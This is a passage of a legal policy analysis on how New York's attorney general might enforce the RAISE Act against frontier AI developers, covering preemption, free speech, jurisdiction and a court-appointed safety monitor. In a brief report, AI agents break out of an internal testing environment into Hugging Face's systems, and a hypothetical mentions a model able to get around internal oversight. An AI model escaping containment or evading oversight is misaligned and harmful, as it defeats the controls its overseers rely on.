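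The lack of a deeming clause could weaken the attorney general's case here. Section 863 applies to "repeated violations of this article", which would naturally let her add up breaches of different duties in the same law. If the RAISE Act had a clause like that, three violations of any kind would be hard to describe as isolated. Without one, she has to win the argument from the general definition.

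The attorney general can also call the failure to send the summary persistent, because the company still hasn't sent it and the definition covers the "continuance" of illegal conduct. That argument gets stronger each month the summary is missing and largely fails if the company sends it before she sues. The false announcement may count as repeated by itself if it "affects more than one person", though a court might want some evidence that readers cared who had tested the model. The late report is the hardest to call repeated or persistent, because DIGIT had it five days after the deadline and it is difficult to name anyone the delay affected.

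The good-faith exception could remove one violation. If whoever wrote the September announcement had asked the engineers and received a plausible but mistaken answer, the statement might have been honest and reasonable. James would then be left with two violations, each of a different duty, and a judge might wonder why a penalty wasn't enough.

Her case would be much easier if the company also failed to send its next quarterly summary. It would then have broken the same duty twice and could no longer say that it had never repeated a violation.

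## Federal preemption, free speech and New York's reach over out-of-state developers

Federal law can defeat a section 63(12) case even if New York law allows it, because the federal Constitution and valid acts of Congress override state statutes. James lost a case on this ground in 2022, and that case resembles a RAISE Act case more closely than the Trump case does.

### The Amazon case

In February 2021 James used the illegality prong to sue Amazon over two of its sites in New York City. She alleged that the company had repeatedly and persistently failed to protect workers from COVID-19, in violation of section 200 of the Labor Law. She also alleged that it had retaliated against workers who complained, including Christian Smalls and Derrick Palmer (Insurance Journal, 2022), in violation of sections 215 and 740. James wanted an injunction to make Amazon's policies match the state's pandemic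 guidelines, and a monitor to check compliance.

Amazon asked the trial court to dismiss the case because of two federal laws, one on workplace safety and one on labor relations. The court refused, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King. In May 2022 the First Department unanimously reversed that decision in *People v Amazon.com* (2022) and dismissed the whole complaint before trial.

The retaliation claims failed because federal labor law preempted them. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", and the judges thought that protests about unsafe conditions plainly qualified. Under *Garmon*, a 1959 United States Supreme Court decision, disputes over conduct that the act clearly protects belong before the National Labor Relations Board, not the states. The judges added that even if the act only arguably protected the protests,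 the claims would still be preempted, because the board was already considering essentially the same allegations and the two proceedings might produce inconsistent results.

The safety claim failed as moot because the state had withdrawn the guidance that James wanted the court to enforce, so the First Department never decided whether federal workplace safety law preempted the claim. Fourteen other states and the District of Columbia supported her request for permission to appeal (Illinois Attorney General, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2022), but no later decision seems to have revived the case.

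The preemption ruling poses little threat to a RAISE Act case at present. Congress wrote a detailed labor statute and created a board to apply it, and the courts have kept states out of that area for decades. No act of Congress gives a federal agency similar authority over frontier AI safety.

The mootness ruling could be more troublesome. Suppose James sued because a developer had ignored a testing promise in its frontier AI framework, and the developer then published a new framework without the promise. The court would have no promise left to enforce, and a monitor would have nothing to check. James could still seek a penalty for the earlier breach, because changing a framework doesn't undo a violation. She could also argue that a company that drops a promise when sued may well break the next one.

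### The executive order and the lawsuits that followed

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. It doesn't override any state law by itself, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, because an executive order directs federal agencies and only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can displace a state statute. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead told several agencies to look for other ways to stop these laws:

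- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
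- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law against deception preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- Agencies had to consider withholding some grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.

The FTC's theory doesn't fit the RAISE Act, which regulates what a developer publishes and reports rather than its model's output to users. The FCC's would fit better, since the Act is largely a reporting law. But the FCC can preempt state law only within its authority over communications networks, and a safety report about the pathogen information a model can provide would be hard to treat as a communications matter. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) notes that 24 state attorneys general from both parties have opposed FCC action that could preempt state AI rules.

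The grant conditions could stop a case without any court ruling. If New York accepted money in return for a binding promise not to enforce the RAISE Act, a section 63(12) suit over violations of the Act would look like an attempt to evade that promise. But the state would first have to agree to the condition, and it could challenge it in court.

The first lawsuit under the new policy came in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that building a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department joined the case, and Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported in October that the two sides were still fighting over what remained. Constantin (2026) reported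 in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department also backed xAI in August against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images.

Little in these cases applies to a law on catastrophic risk. The Justice Department's main argument in Colorado was that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to consider race and sex, and no similar argument applies to a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. Nobody seems to have sued to block the RAISE Act. That could change once the Act takes effect, and a developer that expected an enforcement action could go to federal court first, as xAI did.

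### What Congress might do

Congress could end the dispute by overriding state AI laws, and it has considered several proposals to do so. In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws. As of mid-September no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

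By December the proposals had changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI, including a revised version of Trahan's, and none of them would preempt stronger state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so a broad ban on state AI laws looks less likely than it did a year ago, though lawmakers could still trade one for stricter federal rules. It may also be unclear which state laws count as "stronger". If a federal law required independent audits, which the RAISE Act doesn't, a developer might argue that New York's law was weaker and so no longer protected from preemption.

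If Congress passed a bill like the June draft, the illegality claim would almost certainly fail. James couldn't avoid the ban by suing under section 63(12), since she would still be enforcing a state law aimed at AI development. She would also lose the injunction and the monitor. A fraud claim would be more likely to survive, because the fraud prong applies to a magazine seller as much as to an AI company and so doesn't "target" AI models. A federal bill with broader wording could still block it.

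The White House also has an accord with the leading developers. In early December the two sides set a 31 December deadline for the companies to hire outside safety auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and a nonbinding agreement can't preempt a state law. The accord could even help James, because a company that wrote its promise to hire an auditor into its frontier AI framework would have a duty under New York law to keep it.

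Federal classification rules could also conflict with New York law, though more narrowly. If the federal government lawfully classified the results of a weapons test, the developer couldn't publish them, even if New York required it to. But the RAISE Act lets a company redact its published documents for national security, so a court would probably find that the company could obey both laws. If the laws did conflict, the court would only have to remove a line or two from its order, and the rest of the case would stand.

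### Punishing honest mistakes

The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that challenges government power, argues that the fraud prong of section 63(12) chills honest speech by letting the state punish false statements without proving intent. Someone who can be liable for a sincere mistake may prefer to stay silent.

The Supreme Court has taken that worry seriously. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), a state attorney general accused fundraisers of misleading donors about how much of their money went to charity. The justices unanimously let the case proceed, but stressed that the state had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead. Under the fraud prong, James doesn't have to show either knowledge or intent to mislead, and her burden of proof is lower.

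The usual reply is that advertising gets less protection than charitable appeals or political speech. Since *Central Hudson* in 1980, the Court has held that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A seller can check claims about its own product more easily than anyone else can, and has a financial reason to keep advertising even if mistakes could make it liable. The FTC has long acted against deceptive advertisements without proving intent. If the fraud prong violated the First Amendment whenever it reached an innocent mistake in an advertisement, much of ordinary consumer law would be open to the same challenge.

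Much therefore depends on whether a statement about catastrophic risk is commercial. A claim on a sales page that a model is safe for businesses probably is, while testimony to a legislative committee and a scientist's paper about a new way of testing models are not. A company's public safety page falls somewhere in between. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, partly because Nike was addressing potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, so an AI developer can still argue, as Nike did, that such statements are not commercial speech.

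The developer could also make an argument that was unavailable to Trump and most other defendants under section 63(12). New York requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments. If the attorney general could sue over an honest error made despite reasonable care, the developer could not safely publish the summary, and withholding it would break the law. The RAISE Act's own rule against false statements avoids this problem by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. To avoid a constitutional ruling, a court could apply the same exception to fraud claims over documents the Act requires. That seems sensible, though no court has considered it.

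This defense would defeat a case based only on an innocent false statement. It wouldn't help a company that knew its safety page was wrong, or one that missed a deadline. In the example of the three violations, it might defeat the claim over the false announcement, but James would still have claims over the late report and the missing summary.

### Compelled safety disclosures

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, and most of what the RAISE Act requires is speech. A developer could argue that the Act forces it to publish opinions it may not hold about speculative dangers.

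Two decisions by the federal appeals court for California and other western states support that argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, disinformation and similar material. The court thought the law forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and how they would reduce that risk. The RAISE Act likewise makes a company assess a risk, plan how to reduce it and write the result down.

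The risks are different, though. The reports in both California cases were about content, such as which posts count as hateful or which pages might harm a child. Catastrophic risk under the RAISE Act means deaths, injuries and property damage. If a model can help someone make a nerve agent, that is a dangerous property of a product, and governments often require companies to disclose dangerous properties. (A developer could reply that a model's help consists of words. That is true, but the report describes what the model can do and takes no view on what people should be allowed to read.)

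New York's federal courts have also been more tolerant of disclosure laws. They have upheld Vermont's labels for products containing mercury and New York City's calorie counts on menus, under a lenient test for factual and uncontroversial information. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed a retailers' challenge to a New York law requiring stores to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The retailers called the notice misleading and ominous, but Rakoff considered it factual. This precedent helps James, although a one-sentence notice is much simpler than a framework covering ten subjects.

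The duty to publish a framework is more vulnerable to this objection than the duty to report incidents. In a framework, a company has to explain how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, and that involves judgment. An incident report consists mainly of facts, and the developer sends it confidentially to a regulator. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, it would probably have to strike down the duty to comply with the framework as well, and the attorney general would lose her most useful ground for suing over broken promises. Courts usually try to remove only the invalid part of a statute, so the duty to report incidents would probably survive.

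Free speech protections also limit what a monitor could do. Justice Cohen refused to appoint a monitor for the National Rifle Association partly because he feared chilling its speech. AI companies also lobby legislatures and publish research, though they are not mainly political organizations. If a company needed a monitor's approval before speaking publicly about AI risk, a judge might well consider that a prior restraint, meaning official censorship before publication, which courts almost never allow. A monitor who compared safety statements with test records after publication would raise much less concern.

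### Models in New York and companies in California

A chatbot with customers in Brooklyn easily meets section 1425's requirement that a model be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The requirement is harder to apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use.

If a company trains a model in Texas and only its engineers in San Francisco use it, the model seems to have no connection to New York, so the company could leave it out of its quarterly summaries to DIGIT. If some of the engineers who trained or used it worked in a Manhattan office, the company would probably have to include it because of the words "in part". A company could therefore keep its most capable unreleased model outside the Act by keeping the work out of the state. James would need to find out where people had worked on a model before she could rely on its omission from the summaries.

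Even if the Act covers a model, a New York court needs jurisdiction over the company that developed it. A state's courts can hear any claim against a company incorporated or based there. They can hear a claim against any other company only if the claim relates to what the company has done in the state. New York's rules also require that the company, for example, do business in the state or contract to supply services there.

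A large developer that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers and fails to send DIGIT a report about the same model would have little chance of avoiding a suit on this ground. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight other states filed separate cases against OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Any rulings on jurisdiction in those cases would be useful to James, although they will concern consumer protection laws rather than missing reports.

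Registering with DIGIT probably doesn't mean that a company consents to being sued in New York over any matter. In *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021), the Court of Appeals held that an out-of-state company doesn't consent to all suits in New York just by registering to do business there. But a disclosure statement filed to operate a model in New York would be good evidence that the company operates one there.

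The test is harder to meet with a developer that publishes its model's weights and has no customers, staff or office in New York. If a bank in Manhattan downloads the weights and runs the model, the model is operating in New York and the Act appears to cover it. But a court normally can't base jurisdiction over a defendant on what someone else chose to do, so the developer could owe duties under the Act and still be outside the jurisdiction of New York's courts. A successful objection to jurisdiction would end the whole New York case, including the claims for penalties and an injunction.

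### One state's rules for a national product

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. The December 2025 executive order says that state AI laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers v. Ross*. Pork producers had challenged a California law that banned the sale of meat from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all of the pigs lived in other states, so the law was in effect changing how farmers there built their barns. All nine justices still rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has a large effect elsewhere. The RAISE Act also doesn't obviously discriminate against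 out-of-state developers, since it treats a developer in Albany the same as one in San Francisco.

A developer could still argue that the burden on commerce clearly exceeds the benefit to New York. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how courts should apply that test, so the outcome is hard to predict. But a large developer already has to write almost the same framework for California, and a few extra filings in New York add little to the cost of training a frontier model. The argument would be stronger if many states imposed contradictory rules, since a company can't easily train a separate model for each state.

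The limits on New York's reach are more likely to narrow the order than to defeat the case. A court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to do things outside the state, so a monitor could in principle inspect records in San Francisco. An order to send DIGIT complete and punctual reports would have almost no effect outside New York, but an order not to release a model anywhere until a monitor had seen the test results would let one state judge delay a product for the whole country. The company would have a good argument that the judge should limit such an order to New York, much as Frank excluded SiriusXM's customers outside the state from James's claim for money. Even then, the company might find it easier to delay the release everywhere than to block New Yorkers from using the model.

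## What it would take to put a monitor over an AI developer

Even if a New York court can hear the case, federal law doesn't block it and violations of the RAISE Act count as illegality under section 63(12), James would still have to convince a judge that this particular company needs a monitor. No statute lists the factors, so the best guide is how trial judges have ruled on earlier requests. Engoron appointed a monitor over the Trump Organization, but Cohen refused to appoint one over the NRA. Two disputes over nursing homes help explain the difference.

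### Two nursing home cases

In July 2023 Justice Melissa Crane imposed a health monitor and a financial monitor on four nursing homes that Centers Health Care managed. She explained why she appointed the financial monitor in *People v Abraham Operations Assoc. LLC* (2023), in the Supreme Court, New York County. James had accused the owners of siphoning off government money through other companies they controlled. According to the state's evidence, one of these companies had no employees but collected about $17.2 million from 57 nursing homes in under two years.

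The owners promised to stop paying themselves this way, but Crane thought that wasn't enough, given the "sheer magnitude and variety" of the alleged fraud and the many ways the owners had hidden it. Like Engoron, she didn't require James to prove irreparable harm, but she found it anyway.

Crane was worried about due process because no witness had yet testified and the two sides had not exchanged documents. She concluded that a 1992 Court of Appeals decision about a chain of health clubs allowed her to go ahead. The clubs had long known about the investigation, had learned the underlying facts in negotiations and had been able to oppose the state's motion. The same was broadly true of the nursing homes. An AI developer would therefore have a weak objection if James investigated first and gave it a chance to respond, and a better one if James went to court based on a news story.

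The other case concerned Cold Spring Hills, a large nursing home on Long Island. Its lawyers called James's proposed monitors a "draconian remedy" that would probably close the home, Newsday reported. In October 2023 Justice Lisa Cairo refused to appoint the monitors. According to McKnight's, she considered the request "unwarranted at this juncture" because she had not yet made full findings of fact and the immediate threat to employees' benefits had passed.

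In 2024, after deciding the case, Cairo appointed a health monitor but still refused a financial one. Newsday reported that she had found the home failed to meet the state's standard of care, but had rejected James's claim of "repeated and persistent" financial fraud. This is probably the closest precedent for a RAISE Act case, because Cairo appointed the monitor over a breach of regulatory standards and limited it to the part of the business where she had found the breach. But that breach involved the neglect of frail people, and a late report to DIGIT may not have hurt anyone.

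### What would persuade a judge

The judge would want to know whether the violations are likely to continue. Engoron and Crane expected that they would, while Cohen thought the NRA's new staff and controls made a repeat unlikely. A developer can therefore considerably improve its chances of avoiding a monitor by fixing its procedures before the hearing.

It also matters whether the court can believe the company. The Trump Organization had given lenders false figures, and the state's evidence against the Centers owners included false cost reports. Credibility should count heavily in an AI case, because the RAISE Act depends almost entirely on developers' own accounts of their models and the state has few other ways to learn what happened.

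Neither Engoron nor Crane waited for a company to disobey a simpler order before appointing a monitor. But a judge who shared Cohen's view of monitors as a last resort would want to try a simpler order first. The best evidence James could bring would be that the company had already violated an injunction.

The company would also complain about cost and disruption. A monitor for an AI developer would probably need expensive engineers and cost more than Jones did, but a large developer could afford it. Disruption is the better objection, because the engineers who would have to answer the monitor's questions are also trying to finish the next model.

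In the invented example, a large developer reported an incident five days late, never sent DIGIT a summary of a risk assessment and falsely announced that an outside laboratory had reviewed its newest model. Suppose James sues in November 2027 and asks for a monitor. The company sends the missing summary within a week, corrects the announcement and hires an experienced compliance officer.

A judge would probably refuse the monitor on those facts, because DIGIT can see for itself whether a summary has arrived. The judge might order the company to meet its deadlines and keep evidence that supports its safety announcements. Or the judge might ask the parties to negotiate other measures, as Cohen did, according to NTD's *Judge Denies New York AG's Request for NRA Monitor*.

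Suppose the judge issues that order in January 2028. In April the company sends its next summary on time, but leaves out an assessment showing that a model could get around the company's internal oversight. James learns about it in June from a former employee. The narrower order has failed, and DIGIT couldn't have noticed the omission, because an incomplete summary looks much like a complete one. James would have a strong case for a monitor, even though every violation so far has been about paperwork.

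A developer that ignores its own framework is a better candidate for a monitor from the start. If a company promised an outside test for biological weapons risk before every release, then twice released a model before the results arrived, a judge could order it to wait for the results next time. That order would be specific enough to enforce, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had obeyed it. The possible harm is also much greater than that from a late form.

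The company's best answer would be to offer a sworn statement from a senior officer at each release, listing every promised test and the date the results came in. This would be cheap, and lying in it would be a crime. A judge might well try it before appointing a monitor. The statement would be less convincing if the company's executives had a habit of signing documents without checking them, as Donald Trump Jr. had.

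### An outline of the order

The order would have to begin with an injunction, so that the monitor had something to check. Frank's ruling on SiriusXM suggests that "obey the RAISE Act" would be too vague. The judge would do better to name the duties the company had broken, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours, and any framework promises at issue. The order could then require the company to give the monitor information like this:

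| What the monitor sees | When | RAISE Act duty it checks | What it adds to the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log of possible critical safety incidents | Within 24 hours of each entry | Report incidents within 72 hours | The log itself, including events that turn out not to qualify |
| Every assessment of risk from internal use | When the company sends DIGIT its summary | Send DIGIT a summary every three months | The full assessment |
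| Public statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, with supporting records | Within two days after publication | Make no materially false or misleading statements | The supporting records |
| Changes to the framework | The day the company makes them | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Earlier notice |
| Results of tests the framework requires before a release | Ten days before release, or as soon as they exist | Follow the framework and summarize the results | Early access |
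| The record of a decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | The day of the decision | Follow the framework's process for such decisions | Access to the record |
| Unredacted versions of published documents | On request | Redact only for the permitted reasons | Access to text the company must already keep |

Only the first three rows should apply to the company in the example. It broke no promise in its framework, so a judge would have little reason to let a monitor examine its release decisions. For the company that released models before the test results arrived, the rows on framework changes, tests and release decisions matter most.

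The incident log goes beyond what the Act requires, but the monitor would find it hard to check the 72-hour deadline without it. The New York State Senate's text requires DIGIT's reporting mechanism to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't require the date on which the company learned enough to know that it had to report, so DIGIT might not be able to tell that a report was late. The monitor could also use the log to see whether staff were labeling serious events as minor.

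The monitor would see public statements only after publication, to avoid a prior restraint. She would see test results before a release but couldn't block the release. If she thought the company was about to break a promise in its framework, she could tell the judge, who could hold an urgent hearing.

If the monitor found a violation, she would tell the judge, James and the company at the same time, as Jones had to. She should also tell DIGIT. James doesn't need every technical document the monitor reads, so the monitor should pass on only her findings and the evidence for them.

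The company would pay, but the judge should approve a budget in advance and let the company challenge the bills. The appointment could last one year, which would normally cover four quarterly summaries and at least one major release. It should then end automatically unless James proves another violation. That would be less burdensome for the company than Engoron's three-year minimum and would mostly remove the monitor's financial interest in finding reasons to stay.

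### Whether the monitor may judge the framework itself

Every row of the table concerns whether the company did what the Act or its own framework requires. A monitor would go beyond the Act if she reported that the framework was too weak, for example because it let the company release a model that she considered too dangerous. The company chooses its own thresholds, so a weak threshold isn't a violation and the judge would have nothing to enforce.

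The Act's history supports this limit. The original version prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026 as bill S10456, would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Gounardes would have little need for that bill if the Act already let the state reject a framework for being too permissive.

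The line is harder to draw when a framework uses a word like "adequate". Suppose it promises adequate safeguards before each release. The monitor can check whether the people responsible reviewed the test results and recorded a conclusion. If they concluded that the safeguards were inadequate and the company released the model anyway, it broke its promise. If they honestly concluded that the safeguards were adequate and the monitor disagrees, she should defer to their conclusion. She could fairly report a framework that skips one of the ten required subjects or is too vague to check, because the Act requires detail.

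The developer could also object to having any monitor at all. The RAISE bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors every year, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState. The company would say that a monitor amounts to the same audit. James could answer that lawmakers declined to impose audits on every large developer, including those that had done nothing wrong, whereas she wants a monitor for one company that has repeatedly broken the law. That answer seems good as long as the monitor checks only the duties the company violated, but it gets weaker as the order expands into a general review of the company's safety work.

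### Practical difficulties

Relatively few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them work for the developers. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside experts need the same technical background as company researchers, or companies could "run circles around them". A judge could appoint a lawyer or retired judge who hires specialists, as Jones did. The monitor's narrow task also helps, because checking whether a company ran a test is easier than judging whether the test was any good.

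New York is also building some of its own expertise. A state research center will check AI companies' work rather than rely on their claims, Shanklin (2026) reports in *New York will independently test AI models*. The center will be at Binghamton University and will also train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). A company in a lawsuit against the state would understandably object to a state-backed center as its monitor, but the center could train people whom a monitor might later hire.

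The monitor may also need access to unreleased models. Companies don't always give outsiders much access. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Snyder, the outside researchers who investigated had limited access to company information and only a few days. A court-appointed monitor would be in a stronger position, because a company that defies a court order risks contempt. Records should be enough to answer most questions. If the records conflict, the order could let the monitor's specialists watch the company rerun a particular test.

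The monitor would not need her own copy of the model's weights, and the order should forbid her to take one. A second copy would give thieves another target, and a theft could cause the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent. Her team could work on the company's machines and follow its security rules. A 2026 Illinois law on AI audits similarly requires auditors to follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements, according to DLA Piper (2026).

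Trade secrets are a problem because the monitor has to read what the company hides from its competitors, and court files are normally public. The monitor could write two versions of each report, a full one that the judge keeps sealed and a shorter one for the public. The RAISE Act's exemption from the freedom of information law doesn't mention a monitor's reports, so the order would have to protect any copies held by the attorney general's office as far as the law allows. Sending the reports securely seems easier. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, and a monitor might be able to use something similar.

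A company could use legal privilege to avoid scrutiny by having lawyers attend every safety meeting and then claiming that the notes are confidential legal advice. The order would have to exempt privileged documents, as Engoron's did, but a test score doesn't become privileged because someone emails it to a lawyer. The company should have to list what it withholds and why, and a referee could read disputed documents privately to decide whether they are privileged.

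Cold Spring Hills shows how a conflict of interest can arise after a monitor is appointed. A law firm that had represented two of the home's minority owners bought half of the consulting firm run by Lisa Wickens-Alteri, the home's health monitor. James asked for a replacement from a professional monitoring company, Newsday reported. In January 2026 Cairo removed Wickens-Alteri, ruling that the consulting firm had "forfeited its independence", according to Long Island Press' *Judge removes independent monitor from Woodbury Heights Nursing and Rehabilitation Center* (2026). (The home had changed its name.) Cairo added that the monitor was never meant to be permanent and that the home might no longer need one.

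Conflicts of interest are at least as likely in AI. A specialist may own shares in the developer, have worked for a rival or hope for a job with either. The order could ban financial ties to the developer and its competitors, require the monitor to report any new ones and bar her staff from joining a frontier developer for a year after the monitorship ends. The one-year bar would deter some good candidates, so the judge might have to accept a shorter period.

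James first called for Wickens-Alteri's removal in June 2025, seven months before Cairo ordered it. An AI developer can release several models in that time. Courts can act faster in an emergency, and Engoron ruled on the Trump monitor on the day he heard argument. But a judge can't quickly settle a technical dispute that nobody has explained to him. The order should therefore name a substitute monitor, set short deadlines for documents and reserve time for urgent hearings. Even so, a company might release a model before the judge could act. The judge could punish the violation afterwards but couldn't recover the model's weights if the company had published them.

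### The alternatives

James doesn't have to ask for a monitor, and a judge would want to know why something simpler wouldn't do.

| Option | Who checks the company? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act penalties alone | DIGIT and James, as they do now | Small for the biggest developers, and they only punish past violations |
| Injunction without a monitor | DIGIT and James, backed by the threat of contempt | Hidden violations may stay hidden |
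| Injunction with a monitor | An outsider whom the court appoints | Disruptive, and the company will contest it |
| Settlement with a monitor | An outsider whom both sides accept | The company has to agree |
| Yearly verification under bill S10373 | An outsider whom the company hires | Not yet law, and only once a year |

Penalties are the legally safest choice because the Act expressly authorizes them. They are probably enough for a careless company that has since corrected its practices.

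An injunction without a monitor works well when the state can see a violation for itself, such as a missing summary or transparency report. A company that disobeys can be held in contempt, which is a more serious threat than another capped penalty. But the injunction does little about a skipped test or a misclassified incident unless an employee reports it.

A settlement may be the most likely way for an AI developer to end up with a monitor. If the company agreed, the monitor could even assess whether the framework is good enough. James's office already negotiates something similar after data breaches. Gibson Dunn reports that companies in those cases had to adopt security programs, risk assessments and employee training, "often subject to ongoing oversight". A developer might accept a monitor to avoid a public trial about its safety testing. It might equally decide James's legal theory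 was too uncertain to justify settling. A settlement would also leave open, for the next company, whether section 63(12) covers the RAISE Act.

Bill S10373, which Gounardes introduced on 15 May 2026, would put an outside check on every large developer without a lawsuit (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Each year a "third party verifier" would report on whether the company had followed its framework, where the framework needed more detail, whether the company's redactions were proper and whether its statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. Like the monitor in the outline order, the verifier would not decide whether the framework was strict enough.

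Under the bill, the company would have to hand over everything it had sent to DIGIT, unredacted versions of its published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the assessment. DIGIT would have to issue more detailed rules by July 2028, including on the level of access and the protection of trade secrets. James and DIGIT could read the full report on request, while the public would get a summary. A company that didn't comply would face the same penalties as for other violations of the Act.

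The independence rules are weaker at first. Until the end of 2028, the company could hire any verifier that wasn't an affiliate, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other and payment didn't depend on the results. From January 2029, it would have to use a verifier that DIGIT had accredited for expertise and the ability to handle conflicts of interest. DIGIT could also ban a verifier's staff from taking jobs with frontier developers for a time. But the company would still choose and pay the verifier, who would presumably want to be hired again the next year.

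Verification would complement a monitor more than replace one. A yearly report might reach James months after a dangerous release, while a monitor could warn the judge beforehand. But the report could give James the evidence she needs to sue, which is otherwise hard to get, and a favorable one could persuade a judge that the company doesn't need a monitor.

Illinois has gone further than New York by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in January 2028. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law in July 2026, made it the first state to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors will check each company against its own standards. A developer subject to both states' laws could argue that a New York monitor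 would repeat the auditors' work. But DLA Piper notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. As a compromise, a New York judge could order the company to give James its Illinois audit in confidence, which would cost almost nothing.

By late July, the only recorded action on bill S10373 was its referral to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee on the day Gounardes introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026). Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* lists an identical Assembly bill, A11636. There seems to be no report of either bill moving since. New York's two-year legislative session ends this month, so unless lawmakers pass the bills by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January.

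At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a more ambitious bill, the RAISE Act 2.0. It would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. It would also let the attorney general seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York, StateScoop reported. A developer facing a suit under section 63(12) could cite the bill as a sign that the attorney general can't get such orders now. But a bill that hasn't passed is weak evidence of what an earlier legislature meant, and its sponsors may want a clearer and faster route than a 1956 statute offers.
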